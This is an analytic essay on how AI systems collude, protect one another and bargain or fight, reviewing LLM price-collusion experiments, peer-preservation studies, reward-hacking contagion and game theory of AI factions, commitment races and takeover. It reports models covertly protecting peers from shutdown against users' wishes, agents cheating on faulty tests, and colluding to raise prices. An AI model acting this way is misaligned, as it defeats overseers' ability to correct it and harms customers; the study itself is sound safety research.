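| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek and GPT | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| all four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The index averaged 0.31 across all the mixed markets and 0.40 across the same-model markets, a gap small enough that it could easily be chance. Mixing was associated with more collusion in pairs that included Gemini and less in the other pairs. These results for individual pairs are unreliable, because none is statistically significant after correcting for testing seven markets at once, and the effect for Gemini and GPT changed direction between the two days Lee ran the experiment.

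The market with all four models is the best evidence that variety reduces collusion. Its models colluded much less than those in the average same-model market on both days, and half of its runs ended near the competitive price. But the reason may be GPT's presence rather than variety, because the three two-model markets that included GPT had an average index of about 0.07, nearly as low. GPT's constant drifting kept most of those two-model markets from settling, and only 5 of the 20 four-model runs settled. Testing a market of four different models without GPT would help separate the two effects.

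Lee traces the high prices to the models' opening prices. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell quickly for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude almost stopped changing theirs. A market that included Gemini started higher, so it tended to settle at a higher price.

The high prices look more like habit than conspiracy. In theory, firms keep prices high because they expect rivals to punish a cut, but after round 30 Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its price only 22% of the time, and Claude only 18%. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices stuck at 3.00, where each firm made less than half of what it would have made by competing. In their notes, the models called this a stable cooperative equilibrium. Customers lose either way, but a member of such a group could betray the others with little fear of punishment.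 The same models might therefore be much worse at sustaining a plot in which betrayal brought a large gain.

DeepSeek profited from this passivity. In the two-model markets it earned more than every partner, Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT. With all four models in the market, Claude came out slightly ahead of DeepSeek. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. By charging six cents less, DeepSeek won enough customers to reach an index of 0.87, against 0.59 for Gemini. Gemini thus did the most to raise prices but earned the least of the three models that colluded. Economists have long expected this, since a firm that keeps prices up loses customers to firms that charge slightly less. An AI system that noticed it was getting the worst share of a plot would have more reason to inform on its partners, but Gemini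 had no one to report them to.

Customers scored 0.94 in the four-model market, on a scale where 0 is how they fare under a monopoly and 1 is how they fare under competition. In the all-GPT market they scored −0.11, worse than under a monopoly, even though the firms had failed to collude. AI systems that can't coordinate may still do a lot of harm to outsiders, which is also the worry about conflict between AI systems with different goals.

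### Dividing a market

Two firms can also collude by each concentrating on a different good, so that both face less competition and customers pay more. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of models decide how much to produce of two goods. The researchers graded the collusion in each run from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

Pairs of the same model averaged between 2.80 and 3.20, and pairs from different developers averaged between 2.93 and 3.60. Overall, the cross-developer pairs scored slightly higher (3.22 against 2.98), but with 15 runs of each pairing the difference means little. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no sign that mixing developers reliably disrupts collusion, or that copies of a model collude more strongly.

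Enforcement reduced collusion much more than written rules alone. When an automated system monitored the market and fined or suspended firms that appeared to collude, the average grade fell from 3.10 to 1.82, and the share of severe cases fell from 50% to under 6%. Written rules without penalties only lowered the average to 3.02. But Keppo and colleagues found that their sellers did respond to instructions to avoid collusion, so the effect of rules without penalties seems to depend on the setting. Enforcement also requires an authority to detect and punish collusion, and a successful takeover would remove that authority.

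### Protecting other models from shutdown

Cooperation between AI systems can weaken people's control over them. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes experiments in which models acted to protect another AI from shutdown, against their users' wishes and without being told to. All eight models in the study, from six developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai), did this to some extent.

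The models protected a peer more often if it had cooperated with them before, in some cases nearly always, but they also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. Most acted covertly, but *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly and argued with the user. Open refusal is less dangerous because people find out about it.

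The researchers don't know why the models behave this way. Kahn lists several possibilities, including role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real inclination to preserve other AIs. The behaviour doesn't fit the calculations in the previous section, because these models had no obvious prize to share. An overseer that protects the system it is supposed to check without getting anything in return is a problem even if the two have different goals.

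Models from six developers all protected a peer, but they might protect a rival developer's model less readily than one from their own developer. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) looked for this kind of favouritism in milder behaviour. Five models were told which model another AI was and given chances to comfort it, help it or share resources with it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated their own families better than others, while Grok 4.3 treated its own family worse. Averaged over all the situations, a model's treatment of its own family and of others differed by at most 13 percentage points.

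If the same pattern held for shutdown, having one developer's model oversee another's would help a little with Claude or Gemini and could backfire with Grok. But Cassel and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown a link between this kind of consideration and collusion. A model might console another that is struggling and still report it for misconduct.

They also mention a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents cooperated in an attack. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that agents had joined in from "a general inclination to help their peers". Some gave up points on their own tasks to test techniques for the others. Cassel and colleagues suggest that these agents may have seen the whole group as themselves, in which case they weren't sacrificing anything for others. Hubinger's critics had argued that copies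 of a model could come into conflict because each wants things for itself, but copies that saw the group as one self would have much less reason to.

### Cheating that spreads

AI systems can also misbehave together without agreeing to, if each copies what it sees the others do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that included a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Among agents who saw in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

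Fourteen of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model. In the others, every OpenAI model and two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not be a lasting difference between developers, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheating far more often than GPT-5.5.

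Vaid did not compare cheats written by an agent's own model with cheats written by another developer's, so we can't say whether agents copy their own model's cheats more readily. The closest comparison used identical code, which the record presented as either a teammate's work or the agent's own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied the code when it was presented as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 did when it was presented as their own. At least in this case, agents didn't need to think the code was their own to copy it.

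Extra factions make exposure of a plot more likely only if they decide independently whether to reveal it. If each one sees the others going along and copies them, they may all stay silent, even if they come from different developers.

Copying can also reduce cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning from an honest teammate, and only 2 did after two warnings. Warnings worked less well once the system had accepted the cheat. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the record didn't show whether the system had accepted it. A varied team is more likely to include a model that objects, as Claude Opus 5.5 did. This is a better argument for using several developers than anything in the pricing experiments. However, Vaid arranged for the warnings to appear, so we don't know how often a real dissenter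 would speak up in time.

### From price-fixing to takeover

The pricing experiments leave out the option to inform on partners, one of the main protections against a joint takeover. A firm could undercut its partners, but it couldn't report them for a reward. Human authorities have made reporting attractive. Idowu and colleagues describe a cartel of European truck makers in which MAN revealed the arrangement and avoided a fine of around 1.2 billion euros. Researchers could add the same choice to a pricing game and see whether models from different developers inform on each other more often than copies of the same model do.

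Another difference is that the firms always expected more rounds, while a takeover might happen only once. Afterwards, the strongest faction might no longer need its partners. This should make a takeover plot harder to sustain than collusion on prices.

More capable models could have the opposite effect. Lee's firms ran on cheap models that did almost no reasoning and were far weaker than the best available in late 2026, and much of their collusion came from the prices they happened to start with. Stronger models might deliberately choose a profitable price and punish anyone who undercut it. They might also recognize sooner when betraying the others would be profitable. The experiments so far don't show which effect would be larger.

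The biggest gap in the three pricing studies is that every seller had the same kind of goal, profit for its own firm. The researchers varied the model, its size, its patience or its data, and only patience comes close to a difference in goals. The studies therefore give fairly good evidence that using different developers' models does little by itself to prevent collusion. They give almost no evidence about whether AI systems with different final goals are less likely to attempt a joint takeover. To test the effect of goals, researchers could keep the model fixed and give each copy a different goal, for example by having one seller maximise profit and another the number of customers it serves. The second seller would have a reason to keep its price low however well it understood the first.

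## Why would AI systems with different goals fight when fighting costs both sides?

Two AI factions that want the same computing power could divide it instead of fighting over it. Because a war would destroy part of what they want, some division should leave both better off than fighting. The same is true of human states, yet they still go to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) called this the central puzzle about war. He asked what stops rational leaders from making a deal that would spare them the losses of war.

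Suppose that A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 10. A can expect

0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. A does better to accept any settlement that gives it more than 50, and B any that leaves it more than 30. Every division that gives A between 50 and 70 therefore beats war for both. These divisions make up the bargaining range. Its width is 20, exactly what the two sides together would lose by fighting.

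Being stronger gets A a better deal but doesn't make a deal harder to find. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.8, the range would move to between 70 and 90 and stay just as wide. In general, if the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and war costs the sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Fearon's result assumes that some true probability of victory exists, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide the prize.

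This kind of war requires a disagreement over a prize. Different goals can explain why A and B each care who gets it, but not why they fail to divide it. The economists Baliga and Sjostrom make a similar point about states. They say contested territory and the balance of power can't explain a war unless we also know why the parties didn't settle.

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk extends Fearon's account to highly capable AI systems. Clifton argues that, apart from a few implausible cases, rational agents fight a war they would all have preferred to avoid for one of three reasons. They may hide information about their strength or resolve, be unable to make binding promises, or make demands that turn out to be incompatible. Preferences such as spite make all three problems worse by shrinking the bargaining range.

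### How goals change the bargaining range

The example assumed that A and B are indifferent to each other. Suppose instead that each side values its own result plus *s* times the other's, where a result is a share of the prize minus any cost of fighting. With *s* = 0.5, A values a war at 50 + 0.5 × 30 = 65. A settlement that gives A 30 and B 70 is also worth 30 + 0.5 × 70 = 65 to A, so A would accept anything above 30.

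| How the goals relate | *s* | Shares for A that both prefer to war | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| identical | 1 | any | 100 |
| partly shared | 0.5 | 30 to 90 | 60 |
| unrelated | 0 | 50 to 70 | 20 |
| partly opposed | −0.5 | 57 to 63 | 7 |
| exactly opposed | −1 | none | 0 |

The range of settlements that both AIs would prefer to fighting narrows as their goals move apart, which supports the claim that different goals raise the risk of conflict. But two AIs with unrelated goals still have many such settlements to choose from, and there are none only when their goals are exactly opposed.

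When the range is narrow, a smaller mistake about the other side's strength, or a smaller temptation to break a promise, is enough to start a war. A narrow range doesn't cause a war by itself, because A and B could still agree on 60.

Clifton thinks it quite unlikely that an AI system would want nothing except to harm another, but milder spite could come from training. If developers select the systems that do best relative to their opponents, a system can improve its rank by accepting a loss, as long as its rivals lose more. Drexler's proposal to have AIs compete to produce the best plan might create this pressure if developers score the AIs against each other, though scoring each plan on its merits would avoid it. Spite could also come from misreading human behaviour. People in negotiations often wrongly assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and an AI that learned from them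 might conclude that they want the other side to lose.

An AI may also be unforgiving, meaning it would rather punish a rival indefinitely than accept less than its preferred settlement. Two unforgiving systems could fight forever over preferred settlements as close as 59 and 61, even if their goals were otherwise similar.

### Secrets and bluffing

If both sides are optimistic about winning, there can be no deal that both prefer to fighting. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If A thinks it would win with probability 0.8, it will hold out for at least 70. If B puts its own chance at 0.6, it will hold out for at least 50. Those demands add up to 120, so no split satisfies both, even though at least one side must be overestimating its chance of winning.

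Fearon argues that fully rational opponents shouldn't keep disagreeing about their odds of winning. If each knows that the other has different information, each should doubt its own estimate, and they could agree on the odds by pooling what they know. So he looks for what stops them from sharing that information.

Suppose that A doesn't know whether a war would cost B 10 or 30. In the first case B would let A have 70 to avoid fighting, and in the second it would let A have 90. A can safely demand 70. If it demands 90 instead, it gets 90 from a vulnerable B and a war worth 50 from a tough one. When A thinks there is a 75% chance that B is vulnerable, the larger demand is worth

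0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 = 80.

So A demands 90 and accepts a one in four chance of war.

B could tell A that a war would cost B only 10, but B would say this whether or not it was true, so A learns nothing. Fearon proved that in a model of this kind, announcements that the speaker loses nothing by making don't change the demand or the risk of war. To be believed, a tough B has to do something that a vulnerable B wouldn't dare do, such as mobilising its forces, and this may itself lead to war. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect.

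Sometimes a side can prove its strength only by revealing information that would weaken it. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately, partly because it had better intelligence about Russian forces. Explaining the plan to the Russians might have convinced them to compromise, but it would also have helped them defeat the attack.

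Much of an AI faction's strength would be hard for its rivals to see. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to states racing to build superintelligence, and notes that satellites can show how big a data centre is but not which algorithms it runs. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives three more reasons why opponents might misjudge an AI's strength: nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a chance of winning a war, there are no earlier wars of this type to learn from, and AI systems often behave unpredictably in new situations.

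Goldstein writes about war between AI and humans, so not all of the argument applies to AIs fighting each other. Humans might treat their own victory as certain because they assume that AIs could never be anything but obedient tools, a mistake that a rival AI is unlikely to make. But Goldstein also expects humans and AIs to estimate the odds of winning differently because they analyse the same data differently, and this could happen between two AI systems with very different training. Two AIs with the same goals could also disagree in this way, since the disagreement would come from how they reason.

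Better communication may solve only part of the problem. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) cites earlier research in which communication helped artificial agents overcome a lack of information. But Hammond and colleagues expect the main obstacle to change as AI systems become more capable. Today's systems still have trouble exchanging information even when they want the same thing. Later ones will probably find that easy, but they may choose to keep secrets because secrets help them bargain, and greater intelligence doesn't remove that incentive.

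Different goals give AIs a reason to bluff, since an AI has no reason to deceive another that wants exactly the same state of the world. They also make bluffs harder to detect. An AI can estimate how much a copy of itself would mind losing a data centre by considering how much it would mind, but it can't do this with an AI whose goals it doesn't know. However, even two copies with identical preferences could each hide how many chips they controlled.

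### Promises that nobody can enforce

Now suppose that A and B know everything about each other, but their relative strength is changing. A would win a war today with probability 0.6, but B is about to switch on a new data centre that will cut A's chance to 0.3. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting now. If A waits, B will be able to expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a war, so B will reject any deal that leaves A more than 40. A therefore attacks now if nothing else changes.

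This preventive war is bad for B too, because B can expect only 30 from it. B would rather promise A a permanent 55 and keep 45. But once the data centre was running, B would do better to break the promise, and A knows this in advance.

Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it fears the peace it will later have to accept. It doesn't have to fear a later attack, misjudge its rival's motives or think its rival especially greedy. In the example, A's chance of winning falls by 30 percentage points, more than the 20 that both sides together would lose by fighting, so even the best offer B would later make is too small. After a smaller fall, A might wait, but only if it expected B to be more generous than B had to be.

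B could prevent a war by handing over 45 now, if it could never take it back. That would leave 55 to dispute. A could expect at least 0.3 × 55 − 10 = 6.5 from fighting over that, for a total of 51.5, slightly more than war offers today. But B might not have 45 to give yet. Fearon shows that the rising side may be unable to offer enough at the start, even if it offers everything it can. A might also be unable to protect the 45 once B was stronger. B could instead give up some of its new strength, for example by letting A use half of the data centre.

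Goldstein expects large shifts of this kind between humans and AI because more data and computing power make models more capable, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AI systems may speed up their own improvement. Sudden jumps are especially dangerous because sides whose strength changes gradually can keep adjusting their deal. Between two AI factions, only unequal growth matters. If both double their strength, neither has a new reason to attack. Factions that run the same model on similar hardware would probably keep pace more often than factions whose models come from different developers and are released at different times. Having different developers could therefore lead two factions into a preventive war even if their goals differed only in that each wanted the prize for itself.

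Delaney describes an extreme case in which the first state to build superintelligence becomes so powerful that no one can hold it to its earlier promises. Its rivals might attack beforehand to prevent this, even if the state sincerely offered to share the benefits. Delaney thinks a state that built superintelligence alone would more likely than not become that powerful. A reader who had also studied the question put the chance below 10%, because the state would have to reliably destroy its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the reader is right, the leading state would still have to bargain after its breakthrough, and its rivals would have much less reason to attack.

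Promises also fail when striking first brings a large advantage. If A wins with probability 0.75 when it attacks first but only 0.45 when B does, A can expect 65 from a surprise attack and B can expect 45. Those total 110, so no division of 100 would satisfy both. Christiano's cookie thieves cooperated because they would meet again, but Fearon points out that future meetings can't protect a side that the first attack might eliminate. He doubts that a first-strike advantage often starts wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons before that summer. He thinks the advantage more often narrows the range of stable deals and makes other problems harder to solve.

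Bargaining is also harder when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it thought Stalin would use them to demand more. Goldstein sees a similar problem if humans and AIs bargain over whether an AI may improve itself or whether humans can switch it off, since any concession changes who would win a later war. Transferring computing power would also shift the balance. But Fearon's analysis suggests that the sides can still reach a deal if they can make transfers small enough to avoid a sudden jump in strength. AI factions could exchange computing power in small amounts, so a dispute over chips should be easier to settle than one over a breakthrough algorithm, which a faction either knows or doesn't.

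Some AI systems might want a prize that they can't usefully share. If A and B each need all of the same data centre, half of it is worth nothing to either. They could draw lots, with A having a 60% chance of getting everything. The draw would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, ten more for each than war. But if B lost the draw, it could fight anyway and expect 30 instead of nothing. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes should count as a commitment problem, because the sides have a good deal available but can't make the loser honour it.

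### Copies of one model can fight too

All of these commitment problems can arise even if A and B have the same design and the same ideas about what is worth having. Suppose A and B are copies of one model, and each wants computing power for itself. They belong in the table's row for unrelated goals, because neither cares how much the other gets. If A's hardware is becoming obsolete and B is about to receive new chips, A has the same reason to attack as before.

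Shared reasoning helps the copies avoid conflict to some extent. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, holds that rational agents with the same information should reach the same beliefs about the odds. Two copies reason in nearly the same way, so they are unlikely to disagree just because one of them analyses the evidence strangely. But they can still know different things, because each may have its own customers, human allies and weapons, and neither can discover the other's secrets by examining its own thoughts.

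Copies might also treat their own choice as evidence of what the other will choose, as near-copies can in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a symmetrical standoff, each could reason that if it launched a surprise attack, the other would probably do the same, and both might hold back. This works less well in the preventive war. The weakening copy decides whether to attack, while the strengthening copy decides later whether to keep a promise, so the same reasoning can lead one to attack and the other to break its word. They could avoid this only if each followed a policy that covered both positions, such as keeping any promise it would want a copy to keep.

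Copies that wanted nothing for themselves would face the same problems if they served rival owners.

### Incompatible demands

AI systems could end up at war even if they shared all their information and could make perfectly binding promises. Suppose A binds itself to fight unless it gets 65 out of 100, because it expects B to settle for 35. At the same moment, B binds itself to fight unless it gets 45. Either demand would have been acceptable on its own, since both sides prefer a 65-35 or 55-45 split to war. But the two demands add up to 110, so both sides have to carry out their threats.

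Fearon leaves this cause out because he assumes that the parties will agree on a good settlement if one is stable. Clifton makes the weaker assumption that each agent does what seems best given its beliefs about the others, which may be reasonable but wrong. Being able to make binding promises would have prevented the preventive war, but it makes this kind of conflict possible. It can also lead to a commitment race, in which each side tries to bind itself before the other does.

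Differences in reasoning matter more here than differences in goals. If system A thinks rivals should divide things according to strength and system B thinks they should divide them equally, they may insist on incompatible terms even though each wants only what it considers fair. Two systems that share a standard of fairness are more likely to make compatible demands. But a shared bargaining habit doesn't always help. Two copies of a system that had learned to demand 65 from any opponent would clash unless they recognised each other and realised they were about to clash.

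Goldstein also discusses how enemies keep a war limited once it has begun. Human armies have often relied on focal points, which are obvious limits that each side expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or a ban on gas. These work best when both sides have the same kind of thing to lose. A human government that spares enemy cities hopes that the enemy will spare its own, but an AI may have no cities. Two AI factions, however, would both have data centres to protect, so they could plausibly settle on a rule against destroying them.

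### Do similar designs make peace easier?

In 2020 Clifton replied to Hubinger's claim that similar AI systems would rarely fail to reach bargains. Clifton agreed that greater similarity probably lowers the risk of bargaining failure, but wasn't sure by how much, and asked how similar designs would help agents whose goals still differed.

According to the reply, AIs with similar architectures might find it easier to verify things about each other, which would make secrets and broken promises less of a problem. They would also tend to start with similar beliefs, ways of predicting opponents and ideas of fairness, so they would be less likely to make incompatible demands.

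Systems that share one design might also be more likely to adopt the same safeguards. One proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal, a harmless extra concern that it treats as seriously as its real one. If the AI minds a rival simulating clouds as much as it minds an attack on its owner, the rival can threaten to simulate clouds instead, and nobody gets hurt if it carries out the threat. Some safeguards work only if every side uses them, but Clifton warned that developers might introduce such techniques only after the systems had diverged.

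The same similarity could make threats more dangerous. If A can inspect B closely enough to confirm that B will keep a promise, A can also confirm that B will carry out a threat to destroy a data centre. Because threats are more useful when the victim believes them, B may make more of them, and eventually someone will refuse to give in. Similar systems may also share weaknesses as negotiators. And if developers tune each copy to represent a different client, the copies' beliefs and sense of fairness may diverge, so that they lose some of the advantages of similarity.

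Goldstein's recommendations for avoiding war between humans and AI contain a version of the same trade-off. Goldstein wants developers to make peace easier by building AIs that resemble humans in structure and in how they analyse information. Goldstein also suggests giving AIs a wide range of architectures, so that they think in very different ways and find it harder to unite against people. But if similar reasoning helps humans and AIs keep the peace, then very different reasoning should make it harder for AIs to keep the peace with each other.

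### Would AI systems settle better than states?

Clifton gives several reasons to hope that AI systems could avoid fighting, including two options that human leaders don't have. An AI could let a rival inspect a copy of it until the rival was satisfied about which commitments the AI had made. Two AIs could also bind themselves to a treaty by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry it out.

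AI systems might stop hiding their strength if they could prove it. The strongest faction would reveal its strength so that rivals would give in without a fight. The next strongest would then have to do the same or look weaker than it was, and so would each faction after it, until any that stayed silent would be assumed weak. This reasoning fails if an AI can't prove its strength without also exposing a vulnerability. The two sides could then let copies of themselves examine each other in private and report only what the bargain required. Clifton notes that agents who can exchange information on these terms, and can commit to not misusing it, always have a stable way to avoid a wasteful war.

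A rising faction might also reassure its rivals by making itself unable to exploit its future strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could do this if advanced AI gave it overwhelming power. It distinguishes costly signals, which either show other states that the country doesn't want to dominate them or change its incentives to do so, from foreclosure guarantees, which would make domination difficult or impossible. Only foreclosure guarantees would fully remove the reason for preventive war in the example, because A is worried about what B could do later, not what B intends now. Delaney suggests that one possible guarantee is an AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others. Other countries would still need a way to check that it would refuse.

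Early AI systems may not be able to use these solutions. Clifton thinks they might be capable of starting a destructive conflict well before they can inspect a rival's inner workings or design a trustworthy successor. Even if they could build more transparent successors, a system that tried might take so long that it fell dangerously behind. The third obstacle could last much longer. A rival might only be able to find out how willing a very complex AI civilisation is to fight by running simulations that take a lot of resources, and it could never be sure that it was simulating the actual civilisation.

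Perfect verification and perfectly binding promises would eliminate wars over secrets and broken agreements, but small improvements to today's tools could lead to more wars. Clifton reports that game-theoretic modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk supports the worry that more credible commitments can increase the total losses from conflict, because they encourage agents to make threats more often.

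## How could several AI factions fall into commitment races and arms build-ups?

Conflict can get worse when commitments are more credible, because a faction gains by committing to a demand before its rivals do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver must now swerve or crash. If both drivers do this at the same moment, they crash.

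Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, applied this to advanced AI in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents that choose actions purely for their expected consequences, regardless of how the situation came about. He calls such agents bullies because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in, and cowards because they will give in to a rival who has already committed to a threat, since fighting would have worse consequences. Concern for reputation often keeps people from giving in, since a child who hands over lunch money invites more bullying. This concern has less effect when a single dispute matters more than all the later ones.

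Whether an agent commits "first" depends mainly on how much it knows about the other agent when it commits, rather than on clock time. If A learns that B has committed to taking 60 out of 100, A's best reply is to accept 40. If A commits before finding out, B may have to back down instead. A can therefore lose by learning about B, which gives it a reason to commit while it still knows little. Kokotajlo expects agents to weigh this against the benefits of thinking for longer. They would all be better off if everyone learned more before committing, but each does better by committing a little earlier than the others.

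In his example of how this could end in disaster, two AIs resolve to punish anyone who bullies them but define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, and the other to any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard formulas for a fair division. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of computing power, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which here means 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A has committed to Kalai-Smorodinsky and B to Nash, their demands add up to about 117 units and they go to war, because each fixed its idea of fairness before they met.

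Kokotajlo argues that commitment races reward AIs for committing before they are smart enough to foresee the danger, in reply to the objection that any AI smart enough to be dangerous would see it coming. Threats might also lead to costly fights more often among AIs than they do among people, because an AI might be able to make unbreakable commitments at will by changing its own code. Kokotajlo had a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he notes how badly this could have gone if she had been able to commit to it. He wasn't certain that commitment races were a big problem, and his argument depends on AIs being able to prove their commitments to each other, since an AI won't back down because of a commitment it can't see.

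### Demanding 60 or 40

Slow verification can also cause a clash. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If each needs time to check the other's actions, both may lock in the demand before learning that the other has done so.

Suppose A and B must each commit to demanding either 60 or 40 of a prize worth 100, without knowing the other's choice. Each gets what it demands unless both demand 60, in which case they fight and get nothing. The table shows A's result first.

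| | B demands 60 | B demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 60** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **A demands 40** | 40, 60 | 40, 40 |

A should demand 60 if it expects B to demand 40, and 40 if it expects B to demand 60. If they have no way to tell who should get the larger share, there is also an equilibrium in which both choose at random. Demanding 40 always brings A 40, while demanding 60 brings 60 if B demands 40 and nothing otherwise. The two demands are therefore worth the same on average when B demands 40 two thirds of the time. The same is true for B, so each side demands 60 one third of the time, and they clash in 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of cases, or about 11%.

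Each side gets 40 on average, the same as it would have got by always demanding 40. Neither gains anything from being able to bully the other, and they now risk a war.

With five factions, some pair is much more likely to clash. Suppose each pair has its own prize to divide, and each faction makes the same demand of all the others. If every faction still demands 60 one third of the time, there is a 13% chance that none does and a 33% chance that exactly one does. In the remaining 54% of cases, at least two factions demand 60 and clash.

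This calculation holds the one-third rate fixed for illustration, which is reasonable if a war with one rival leaves a faction's other deals intact. But if a faction would lose everything in any war, the equilibrium rate falls to about 10%, and the chance of a clash among the five falls to about 8%. Adding factions therefore makes war more likely only if the factions don't become careful enough to offset the added risk.

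A shared convention could prevent these clashes. If everyone expects the side that already holds a resource to demand 60 and the other to demand 40, neither side has a reason to demand a different amount. AI systems trained in similar ways would be more likely to share such a convention.

### Making commitments safer

An AI could make its commitment depend on its rival's. DiGiovanni gives the example of an AI that will cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma if and only if the other has committed to the same strategy. This works only if each side can check the other's commitment and the two commitments are compatible. For example, A might accept an equal split if B does too, while B might accept a split according to strength if A does too. Neither condition is then met, so they still have no agreement. Copies of one model might share a rule from the start, but rival developers would probably have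 to agree on one.

A waiting period before commitments became binding would also help if it gave each side enough time to check on the other. But every faction would have to observe it, because one that ignored it could commit first.

A reader of DiGiovanni's agenda thought smart agents could solve the problem by responding to threats in a way that removes any reason to make them. For example, if A thinks 50 is fair and B demands 60, A could give in only 80% of the time. B would then get 48 on average, less than if it had asked for 50. DiGiovanni replied that B might already have committed to its demand, assuming A would use some other policy. A's policy deters only rivals that know about it, and in a commitment race, a rival that waits to learn the policy may lose the chance to commit first.

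Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer formalised another approach, safe Pareto improvements, in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A *safe* one is a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. The usual method is to make conflict less destructive while everyone still bargains as if it were as destructive as before.

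The two sides could, for example, each keep their original demand but add a renegotiation clause. If both have the clause and are about to fight, each proposes a fallback, and they accept the fallback if both proposed the same one. In the 60-or-40 game, the fallback could give each side 40, which is what it would have got by conceding. If each side still demanded 60 one third of the time, it would get about 44 on average instead of 40, and there would be no wars.

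But demanding 60 would no longer carry any risk, because it would bring either 60 or 40. Both sides might as well demand 60 every time, and each would end up with 40 again. If they could each demand 90, they might end up with only 10 each. Economists call this moral hazard, and it is why insured drivers may take less care. DiGiovanni therefore expects a rival to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands. The test could be whether an agent would have made the same demand if its rival had refused to take part, or whether it would have done so if the agent had *expected* its rival to refuse. Researchers don't yet know which test a rival would insist on.

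Surrogate goals, such as minding simulated clouds as much as a real attack, are a kind of safe Pareto improvement. Suppose A has this goal, and B would lose 10 units of utility by carrying out a threat to destroy A's data centre but only 1 by simulating clouds. B does better to threaten the clouds, because A is just as likely to give in to either threat. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld came up with the idea of surrogate goals in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

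A can adopt a surrogate goal without B adopting one, but B has to believe that A really cares about it and be willing to threaten it instead of the data centre. Renegotiation requires more, because both sides must have the clause and propose the same fallback. Neither method requires the sides to agree on what is fair, which makes both methods especially useful to AIs that reason differently. However, such AIs may also find it harder to recognise each other's clauses and surrogate goals.

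Timing could prevent both methods from working. An AI may have to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise it could make a high demand knowing that any punishment would later fall on something it didn't originally care about, and rivals might refuse to cooperate. A developer could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes an AI that isn't allowed to change its values without human approval, a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war between AIs had killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests allowing an exception for such cases, but a misaligned AI might use it as cover for other changes to its values.

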